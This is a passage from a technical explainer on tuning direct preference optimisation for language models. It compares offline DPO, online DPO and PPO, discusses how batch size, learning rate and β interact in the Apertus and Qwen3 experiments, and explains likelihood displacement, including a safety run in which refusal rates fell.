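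The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when the rejected answer loses probability, other answers must gain it. Nothing in the loss requires the chosen answer to gain any. Since all answers share the network's weights, training on the chosen and rejected answers can also change the probability of a third answer by accident.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that every policy PPO can reach from a given set of preferences also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises this loss. In its example, a policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.1, the rejected answer 0, and an answer outside the data 0.9. This policy fits the comparison perfectly. During PPO, however, it would generate the answer outside the data nine times out of ten, and the KL penalty would lower its reward if the reference model rarely gave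 that answer.

A reward model isn't trained on the answers missing from the preference data either, and may score them very inaccurately. PPO's advantage is that it applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy currently generates. Offline DPO depends more on the choice of pairs. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both answers in every pair, which at least covers what the policy is likely to generate at the start of training. Public datasets often lack even that coverage.

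### Online DPO

Online DPO addresses the missing answers by making new pairs throughout training. Each update works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, without answers.
2. The current policy writes several different answers to each prompt.
3. A reward model or LLM judge scores the answers.
4. For each prompt, the program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, often the best with the worst.
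5. The program updates the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs. The updated policy writes the answers for the next batch.

An undesirable answer that has reached a probability of 10% has about a 72% chance of appearing at least once among 12 samples. If the judge gives it the lowest score, it becomes the rejected answer and the update lowers its probability. In offline training, that answer might never appear in a pair.

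Changing how the policy samples its answers can also bring online DPO closer to the RLHF objective. Shi and colleagues analysed a scheme called PILAF, which sometimes draws both answers from the current policy and sometimes draws one from a version pushed further away from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. With this sampling, the online loss approximates the RLHF objective, but the approximation becomes less accurate as the range of rewards grows. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 in their GPT-2 experiments, RLHF's advantage grew with the multiplier.

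Fresh pairs can't teach the policy anything it is unable to represent, and they make the judge's mistakes part of the training signal. They also contain only answers the policy already writes, so if all 12 answers to a prompt are too short, the judge can only choose the best of the short ones.

The report on Apertus 1.5 directly compares offline and online DPO at a current scale. Xu and colleagues trained an intermediate version of the 8-billion-parameter model in four ways after SFT. To mix offline and online DPO, they added 256 offline pairs to the 256 online pairs in each update. The scores below are averages over benchmarks the team used during development and over others it held out to check for overfitting.

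| Training after SFT | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO did better than offline DPO on both averages, but offline training accounted for more than half of the improvement on the development benchmarks. The table doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers, because offline DPO also used a length-normalised loss, a different β and a lower learning rate, and its answers came from 24 other models, some far larger than Apertus.

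Because of a software error in some earlier runs, the initial model wrote the answers throughout, so the data were the model's own but were not updated as it trained. The best of these runs still improved the average by 4.4 points over SFT, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO from the same checkpoint. Some of the benefit of online DPO may therefore come from using the model's own answers, even when they are not refreshed during training.

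Combining offline and online data scored best in the table, but online DPO alone matched the mixture when the team repeated the comparison on four final SFT checkpoints. The final recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model uses only online DPO, because the small earlier gains did not justify another data stream and training stage.

The 70-billion-parameter model still goes through offline DPO first, because online DPO alone left its answers too short. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had shortened its answers from an average of 367 tokens to 253. Online DPO from that point shortened them further, to 231, while offline DPO lengthened them to 501. Offline DPO also had a slightly higher benchmark average, 56.1% against 55.5%, but 10.6% of its outputs were degenerate, compared with 2.2% for online DPO. The lengths probably differed because the offline pairs contained useful, longer answers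 from other models, which this model rarely produced when sampled online.

### Stopping before the minimum

When the policy can fit every label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow and never reaches a minimum. Engineers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data, so the resulting policy depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the starting model, as well as on β. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) argues from an analysis of the gradients, without experiments, that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones, which makes the result depend heavily on how well SFT prepared the model.

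PPO can fall short of its optimum too. Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's worse performance than DPO in the 2023 sentiment task to a weak reward model, trained for only three passes. But DPO also did better when PPO received the classifier's true scores, and a weak reward model can't explain that result. Poor optimisation by PPO is the more plausible cause, because under their theory ideal RLHF with a perfect reward should at least match DPO.

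### DPO against PPO in practice

The larger comparisons of 2024 favoured PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO outperformed DPO in every test. The tests used Llama models and included safety data and programming problems. Some gave PPO a perfect reward signal, a condition in which Shi and colleagues expect RLHF to have an advantage.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the Tülu 2 models to compare the effects of the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Larger reward models improved maths results by up to 5% but did little elsewhere. One of the researchers later wrote in the newsletter Interconnects (2024) that results usually vary less between versions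 of an algorithm than between popular datasets. For a team with mediocre preference pairs, improving them is probably a better first step than replacing DPO with PPO.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared PPO with offline DPO, which differ in both how they update the policy and the age of the answers they learn from, so its results mix the two effects. The Apertus results from 2026 partly separate them. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning from the same SFT model, using automatic checks of whether an answer followed its instructions for the reinforcement learning. Online DPO used an LLM judge instead of these checks, yet roughly matched reinforcement learning on IFEval. On Multi-IF, which extends the test to conversations in eight languages, the model scored 74.0% after SFT, 77.2% after offline DPO, 81.4% after online DPO and 83.0% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement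 learning followed by online DPO reached 84.5%.

Online DPO thus came within two points of reinforcement learning on a task that suits automatic checks, while offline DPO was well behind. This suggests that a good part of PPO's advantage over offline DPO came from training on the policy's current answers. The evidence is indirect because the Apertus methods also received different kinds of feedback, and the reinforcement-learning stage trained on many tasks besides instruction following.

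### What each method costs

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes DPO as needing less computing power, training time and engineering effort than PPO. This applies only to offline DPO, and only if suitable pairs already exist. For Apertus, the 24 models generated about 6.2 million answers to make the offline dataset, and a judge with 235 billion parameters scored them. Once the pairs exist, however, a team can reuse them for any number of training runs and settings, and other groups can use them without running the judge.

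Online DPO must generate new answers in every run. For the smaller Apertus model, one pass over about 243,000 prompts required 2.9 million answers. The online stage for the larger model used 144 supercomputer nodes for just under 12 hours, 16 of them for the judge. The amount of computation is close to that of reinforcement learning, although online DPO still needs no value model.

Reinforcement learning can learn from more of the answers it samples. When online DPO keeps only the best and worst of 12 answers, it discards the other ten after scoring them. A method such as RLOO learns from all 12 scores and from the size of the differences between them. Reinforcement learning can also use exact rewards directly, for example from a program that runs code or checks a sum, and a separate reward model can score answers to prompts that no annotator has seen. Online DPO shares this last advantage,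 since its judge can score new answers too. Offline DPO has neither advantage, but a group without the computing power for repeated sampling can still use it to train on human comparisons.

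## Batch size, learning rate and β

In offline DPO, batch size, learning rate and β all affect how far the policy moves from the reference model, so a change in one can cancel or magnify a change in another. Batch size seems to matter least. A poor combination of learning rate and β can leave a model worse than it was before DPO.

### How software builds a batch

A graphics processor often has room for only one or two preference pairs at a time, because it also has to hold the model and the intermediate results of the calculation. The number of pairs it handles at once is the per-device batch. Several processors can work on different pairs in parallel. Each can also process several per-device batches in a row and add up their gradients before the weights change, which is called gradient accumulation. The total number of pairs behind one update is the global batch, and this is what DPO papers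 usually mean by "batch size":

global batch = per-device batch × processors × accumulation steps

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, used a batch size of 128 pairs for two datasets. Each processor handled one pair at a time, with eight processors and 16 accumulation steps for the first dataset, and four processors and 32 steps for the second. Apart from rounding, both arrangements give the same update, because each pair has a single loss value and the average over 128 pairs doesn't depend on how the software divides them.

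One experiment seems to contradict this. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained models with a global batch of 256 on eight processors, using either two pairs per device and 16 accumulation steps or four pairs and eight steps. They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4's. They conclude that smaller per-device batches can do harm, but in their table the models trained with two pairs per device scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher. The experiment also used their own method, TPO, which adds an imitation term for a third, "gold" answer. Software may average that term over tokens in a way that depends on the per-device batch, so the result is weak evidence about DPO.

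### One rejected answer per pair, whatever the batch size

In some other kinds of training, a larger batch gives each example more negatives. The best-known case is contrastive learning, which engineers use, for instance, to train search models that match questions with passages. A batch contains B questions, each with its correct passage. For any one question, the program treats the other B − 1 passages in the batch as wrong answers, known as in-batch negatives. If s_ij is the model's score for question i with passage j, the loss on question i is

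−log [exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_iB))]

A batch of 128 gives each question 127 negatives, and a batch of 512 gives it 511, so the task becomes harder as the batch grows. A model that scores every passage equally has a loss of log 128 = 4.85 with the smaller batch and log 512 = 6.24 with the larger one.

The DPO loss on a batch is just the average of the losses on its pairs:

(1/B) × [−log σ(margin₁) − log σ(margin₂) − … − log σ(margin_B)]

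Each margin depends only on one prompt, its chosen answer and its rejected answer. Each pair therefore has one negative whether the batch holds 8 pairs or 512, and the loss always starts at 0.693. Some variants of DPO use several rejected answers per prompt, but those have to be in the dataset.

This makes gradient accumulation more useful in DPO than in contrastive learning. If a search model's batch of 128 is processed as 16 smaller batches of eight, each question is compared with only seven negatives unless the program takes special measures. A DPO batch of 128 split in the same way is equivalent to one processed all at once. A group with a single processor can therefore use the same batch size as a group with a cluster, although each update takes longer.

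DPO could in principle borrow rejected answers from other pairs, but this would take a lot of computation and probably teach the model little. A search model turns each question and passage into a list of numbers once, and can then compare any two of them with little computation. A language model would have to calculate the probability of every borrowed answer after every prompt. For 128 pairs with one rejected answer each, that means 128 × 127 = 16,256 additional calculations per update for the policy, and as many for the reference model. Most of the borrowed answers would also be irrelevant to the prompt, such as a soup recipe in reply to a question about tax, and the model hardly needs to learn that these are bad answers.

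### Noise and the number of updates

Batch size still affects DPO because larger batches give steadier updates but fewer of them. Averaging over more pairs reduces gradient noise in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 512 has half the noise of a batch of 128 but gives a quarter as many updates per pass. The Apertus preference dataset has 245,898 pairs, so one pass takes about 7,680 updates at a batch size of 32, 1,921 at 128 and 480 at 512.

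How much batch size matters depends on the learning rate. Most teams train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size. If the gradient is steady, the weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every update. When the gradient is mostly noise, the noise increases the divisor, so the weight moves less in the useful direction.

Suppose noise dominates and a team raises the batch size from 128 to 512. The noise halves, so each update makes about twice as much progress, but there are only a quarter as many updates. Progress over one pass through the data roughly halves, and doubling the learning rate should restore it. This calculation is idealised, because the gradient also changes as the policy learns, but it gives a prediction to compare with real training runs.

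### The Apertus grid

Xu and colleagues varied all three settings in 60 offline DPO runs with the standard loss. They started from the fine-tuned version of Apertus 1.0 8B, the predecessor of the model described earlier, and tried every combination of four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, five values of β from 0.01 to 1, and batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512. They ranked the runs by their average score on 16 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 47.8%.

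The ten best runs scored between 51.4% and 51.9%. They included all three batch sizes, and the team concluded that DPO was not very sensitive to batch size. By contrast, nine of the ten used one of the two highest learning rates, and none used a β of 0.5 or more.

Six of these runs can be compared directly because they share a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and cover all three batch sizes at two values of β. The table below also includes the two runs among the top ten with a batch size of 512 and twice that learning rate. MGSM contains school maths problems in 11 languages, Multi-IF tests instruction following in eight, and ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic statements about minority groups.

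| β | Batch size | Learning rate | Average | MGSM | Multi-IF | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 512 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.8 | 52.9 | 58.7 | 66.5 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.6 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.5 | 51.6 | 60.2 | 57.0 |
| 0.1 | 512 | 10⁻⁶ | 51.7 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
| 0.05 | 512 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.9 | 52.8 | 56.3 | 64.4 |
| 0.05 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.4 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
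| 0.05 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.4 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| 0.05 | 512 | 10⁻⁶ | 51.4 | 51.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Before DPO | | | 47.8 | 43.9 | 59.7 | 78.5 |

At a given β and learning rate, batch size changes the average score by at most 0.5 points, but some individual scores change much more. With β = 0.1, reducing the batch size from 512 to 128 lowers the ToxiGen score by 9.5 points, and with β = 0.05 it lowers the MGSM score by 3.5 points. Gains on other tests, such as one of truthfulness, keep the average almost level.

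With β = 0.1, a batch of 512 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gives nearly the same three scores as a batch of 128 at 5 × 10⁻⁷, as the rough calculation predicts when the batch is four times as large and the learning rate twice as high. With β = 0.05, the ToxiGen scores match exactly, but MGSM differs by 2.3 points. Much of the apparent effect of batch size may therefore come from how far the policy moved. Xu and colleagues don't interpret their scores this way, and the table gives only one score per setting, with no estimate of random variation.

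The grid has other limits. Its smallest batch is 128, so it can't show what happens with batches of 8 or 16. The team published only the ten best runs, and batch size may matter more at settings that worked badly. The team also didn't vary the language of the training pairs, so the multilingual scores show how batch size affected other languages for one training set, but not which batch size suits pairs written in, say, Swahili.

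### Batch size for small datasets

In practice, most languages have too few preference pairs. Saeidi and colleagues looked for good settings at several dataset sizes, using 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and English data. They tried batch sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256 with four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and reported which size worked best for preference-training methods in general, including DPO.

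| Pairs | Best batch size | Updates in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 313 |
| 20,000 | 64 | 313 |
| 60,000 | 128 | 469 |

The dataset grows twelvefold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the number of updates only triples. This suggests that a run needs at least a few hundred updates, and that smaller batches help with smaller datasets mainly because larger batches would give too few updates.

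The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Saeidi and colleagues don't give scores for the different batch sizes, so the best may have scored only a tenth of a point higher than the next best. A batch of 32 was the smallest they tried, and a smaller one might have worked better for 5,000 pairs. For the comparison on 60,000 pairs, they took the DPO model from an earlier project instead of training their own. TPO did best on those 60,000 pairs with a batch of 256, which gives only 234 updates.

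The Apertus grid is consistent with these results, because a dataset the size of the final Apertus one gives 480 updates even with a batch size of 512, slightly more than any run in the table above. With 2,000 pairs, the same batch size would give only four. A group with that little data could use a batch size of 16, which gives 125 updates per pass, or make several passes and watch for over-optimisation. Copying a batch size of 128 from a large English project would give about 16 updates per pass, and one or two of those would fall within the usual warm-up, while the learning rate is still rising.

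Batch size also affects how often a minority language appears in an update. In the final Apertus dataset, 2.4% of the pairs use prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection. A random batch of 512 contains about 12 of these pairs, and a batch of 128 contains about three. With a batch of 32, 46% of updates would include none. Every pair still appears once over a full pass, and AdamW averages gradients over several updates, so these gaps may do little harm, though none of these sweeps tested this.

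### How β and the learning rate interact

The learning rate sets the size of each update, while β determines how soon a pair stops contributing to updates. Suppose training has made the chosen answer's log-ratio 40 higher than the rejected answer's. With β = 0.1, the margin is 4 and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. With β = 0.01, the margin is 0.4 and the weight is still 0.40, so the pair continues to push the two answers apart. A low β with a high learning rate therefore allows the policy to move a long way.

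A second Apertus grid shows the interaction clearly. It used the length-normalised loss, in which the margin is

β × [log-ratio of chosen answer ÷ its tokens − log-ratio of rejected answer ÷ its tokens]

In the standard loss, small changes to each token add up over a long answer. Suppose a chosen answer of 500 tokens has a log-ratio of +10 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of −2. Both have an average change of 0.02 per token, in opposite directions. With β = 0.1, the standard margin is 0.1 × (10 + 2) = 1.2, and the long answer accounts for 1.0 of it. With length normalisation and β = 25, the margin is 25 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 1.0, and each answer accounts for half.

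Dividing by length makes the numbers inside the brackets much smaller, so β has to be larger to produce a similar margin. The equivalent β in standard DPO depends on the length of the answers, so a β of 25 with length division acts like 0.25 for answers of 100 tokens and 0.025 for answers of 1,000.

Xu and colleagues fixed the batch size at 128 and measured the same average score on 16 benchmarks. "No gain" means the score did not improve on the starting model's 47.8%, and a dash marks a combination they did not try.

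| β | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.0 | 49.4 | No gain | No gain |
| 2.5 | 47.8 | 51.1 | No gain | No gain |
| 5 | No gain | 51.9 | 50.4 | No gain |
| 25 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 53.4 |
| 50 | – | 50.4 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| 100 | – | 49.3 | 50.4 | 51.0 |

At the lowest learning rate, DPO barely changes the model. At 10⁻⁶, a β of 5 or less produces no improvement, while a β of 25 gives the best result in the grid, 5.5 points above the starting model, compared with a gain of 4.1 for the best run with the standard loss. With β at 50 or 100, the policy stays closer to the reference model and the gains shrink again. The team therefore used β = 25 for all its later offline training.

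The effect of batch size in the first grid is small compared with these differences. However, an average can hide a bad choice of β. Three of the ten best runs with the standard loss had a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and differed only in β.

| Test | Before DPO | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| AlpacaEval (English chat) | 5.1 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 44.4 |
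| GSM8K (English maths) | 56.6 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| MGSM (maths in 11 languages) | 43.9 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 48.1 |
| IFEval (English instructions) | 60.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in eight languages) | 59.7 | 58.7 | 56.3 | 50.8 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 improved English chat and English maths, but it lowered multilingual maths by nearly five points and multilingual instruction following by eight. A team that checked only the average, or only English chat and maths, would have had no reason to avoid the lowest value. English instruction following also got worse, so language doesn't fully explain the losses. The two maths tests also differ in more than language, because the GSM8K prompts include eight worked examples and the MGSM prompts include none. Even so, these results are a good reason to include tests in other languages when tuning β for a multilingual model.

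### The same settings at five model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues ran the most detailed study of learning rate and β. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 pairs, using the standard DPO loss and a fixed batch size of 128. They tested every size with the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and added further settings that looked promising.

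At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo ratings express the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, on which a lead of d points means a winning probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 295-point lead means winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the fine-tuned starting model by 176 points, or 73.3% of comparisons, but the worst settings left the model below its starting point. The researchers trained each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between identical runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be mainly due to chance.

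The best learning rate also depended on which tests were used. The team used four chat benchmarks with an LLM judge, and seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following that need no judge. The table gives the learning rate of the best setting, in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Model size | All 11 tests | Chat tests | Tests without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7 billion | 8 | 4 | 8 |
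| 4 billion | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14 billion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, larger ones did best overall with lower learning rates. But at 8 billion, the best rate for the tests without a judge was ten times the best rate for chat. The best β across all 11 tests was 0.01 at every size, but this was the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower. Several of the learning rates in the table are also at the edge of the range tested.

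The chat results don't seem to reflect just one judge's preferences. For models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, a second judge from another developer ranked the nine common settings in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality for the judges to distinguish reliably. Very small models are therefore poorly suited to searching for settings by chat quality.

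### Why validation loss is a poor guide

Machine learning engineers often choose settings by validation loss, the loss on examples kept out of training. Mahadik and colleagues tested this method on 1,300 held-out pairs. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Choosing the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53 across all tests and 0.62 on the chat tests. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst one for chat.

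β changes the scale of the loss, which is part of the problem. If the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers differ by 10, the same policy has a loss of 0.644 with β = 0.01 and 0.513 with β = 0.04. But comparing only runs with equal β didn't solve the problem. The rank correlations between low loss and good test results were then −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67, from the smallest model to the largest.

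Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, doesn't depend on the scale of β. On the training pairs, it ranked the learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. For the three larger models, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11, which is consistent with the weak link between reward accuracy and answer quality in the earlier Pythia experiments.

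### Moving settings to another model or dataset

Teams often tune DPO on a small model to save money and then reuse the settings on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with the nine settings common to all five model sizes. A small difference in size did not guarantee a successful transfer. The best setting at 0.6 billion parameters was also the best at 1.7 billion, but at 4 billion that setting had a regret of 0.997, almost as bad as the worst available. Moving from 0.6 to 8 billion, a much bigger jump, gave a regret of only 0.287.

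The ranking of settings did not always carry over between model families, even at similar sizes. The rankings for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model were similar, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was −0.67 between Qwen3 at 4 billion and Llama at 3 billion, and −0.40 between the two 8-billion models.

Xu and colleagues had mixed results when they reused settings. They used the offline settings from Apertus 1.0 8B for Apertus 1.5 8B without a new search. To check them, they multiplied the learning rate by five on an intermediate version of the newer model, and the benchmark averages changed by at most 0.1 points.

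Online DPO was harder to transfer to the larger model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1 had worked best. Learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ each gave a gain about one point smaller. The team then tried the best setting and two gentler ones on the fine-tuned Apertus 1.0 70B.

| | Before DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.35 |
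|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 46.3 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Maths | 27.2 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 29.3 |
| Multilingual tests | 55.8 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| Chat | 6.4 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Answer length in tokens | 280 | 160 | 246 | 253 |

With the setting from the smaller model, the coding score fell by 16 points and the maths score by more than six, and answers became 43% shorter. The overall average still rose, because chat, safety and several other scores improved. The gentler settings avoided nearly all this damage. For the final 70-billion-parameter model, which went through offline DPO first, the team kept β at 0.1 but halved the learning rate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and doubled the batch to 512 prompts.

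Changing the dataset can affect the best setting as much as changing the model. Mahadik and colleagues retested their nine settings with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on the original data was the worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. The smallest model had the same best setting on both datasets.

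The researchers treat this as an effect of the preference data, but the number of updates also changed. With the batch size still at 128, one pass through UltraFeedback took about 469 updates, compared with about 2,030 for the original dataset. The larger models' best learning rate on UltraFeedback was 4 × 10⁻⁶, two to four times as high as before, which would partly make up for the fewer updates. Their best β also rose, from 0.01 to 0.04, and a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so the number of updates is unlikely to explain everything. A run with a batch size of 32 would have given UltraFeedback about 1,875 updates and separated the two effects.

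A team that copies settings from an English project to train in another language will have a different dataset, of a different size, and often a different base model. None of the 11 tests used by Mahadik and colleagues targets a language other than English, so their results don't show whether language makes a further difference. But the changes they did study are enough to make copied settings unreliable.

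### Searching with partial runs

A new search takes a lot of compute if every run has to finish. Training the 14-billion-parameter model took an average of about 165 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours per setting, not counting evaluation. Mahadik and colleagues therefore saved versions of each model during training and checked how early they could see the final ranking of the settings.

The ranking of settings after 600 updates, about 30% of a full run, had a correlation with the final ranking across all tests of between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the setting that led after 600 updates was also the best at the end, whereas the one carried over from the 1.7-billion model had been nearly the worst. A short run on the model a team intends to use can therefore be a better guide than a full run on a smaller one.

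Early rankings can still mislead. After 96 updates with UltraFeedback (20% of training), the chat ranking for the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final order. By 144 updates it had reached 0.72. It is safer to use partial runs to drop the weakest settings than to pick a winner. A team that trains nine settings to 30% and finishes only the best three uses the compute of 4.8 full runs instead of nine. This saves the most compute for big models, but their early rankings were also the least reliable in this study.

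Software can also use the results so far to choose the next setting to try. In simulations based on the Qwen3 runs, several such methods found better settings than random search when they had time for eight full runs on each of two parallel workers. With time for only one full run on each, none beat random search, because time usually ran out before there were enough results to guide the choice.

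## What training against the rejected response does

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one gave a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same margin and loss, but the policy is then about 55 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer (e⁻⁴ ≈ 1/55).

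In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers over training, even though the loss falls. Several groups had already reported this effect. Any probability that the chosen and rejected answers together lose goes to other answers, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed experimentally. The amount of harm depends on which answers become more likely.

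### Pairs that are too similar

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in a simple setting, where prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement and the answer was a single token. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

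| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
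| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability moved to harmless variants of the chosen one, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some probability moved to tokens that meant the opposite of the chosen one.

This can happen because of how a language model scores tokens in its last step. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list of numbers for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its list and the hidden state, and the scores determine the probabilities. To widen the gap between the scores of two tokens, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Anything the two lists have in common cancels out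 in the subtraction.

Suppose each token is represented by two numbers, the first of which measures negation. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along (−1, 1), away from negation. A step half that size changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.5 and of "Yes" by +1.5. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end with 0.68, 0.03 and 0.29. The score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as intended, but both tokens have lost probability to "Yes". Real training also changes the tokens' own numbers, which this example holds fixed.

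For answers of many tokens, the hidden states at every position matter. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

H_c is the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen answer, H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dot is an inner product. If H_c is (3, 1), a rejected answer with H_r = (3, 2) has a score of 11 − 10 = 1, and one with H_r = (1, −2) has a score of 1 − 10 = −9. The theory predicts more displacement for the first rejected answer because its score is higher.

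Researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores. In the UltraFeedback data, the order of the scores matched the severity of displacement perfectly. Training on high-scoring groups made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on low-scoring groups made them more likely. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, because nearly all hidden states in current models have positive inner products with one another, and a longer rejected answer adds more of these positive terms to the score.

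The same experiments tested an explanation from an earlier paper. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that only a few tokens differ. For example, two solutions to a sum might be identical except for one wrong digit. Up to that digit, the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. After it, the same words follow almost the same text, so the pushes still largely cancel. Any remaining imbalance is towards the push on the answer with less predictable tokens, because the push on a token's own score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. A chosen token with probability 0.95 gets an upward push of 0.05, while a rejected token with probability 0.60 gets a downward push of 0.40.

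Edit distance did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests, where the chosen answers usually became more likely whatever the distance. But their general chat data probably contained few pairs that differed by a single digit, so the result doesn't rule out displacement for corrected maths solutions.

### A safety run that reduced refusals

Displacement did serious damage when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

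Both models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of prompts the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. On those prompts, DPO made one refusal less likely relative to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

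Pairs of two refusals were only part of the problem, since training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate. The pairs that caused the problem all contained two answers of the same type.

### Squeezing towards the likeliest tokens

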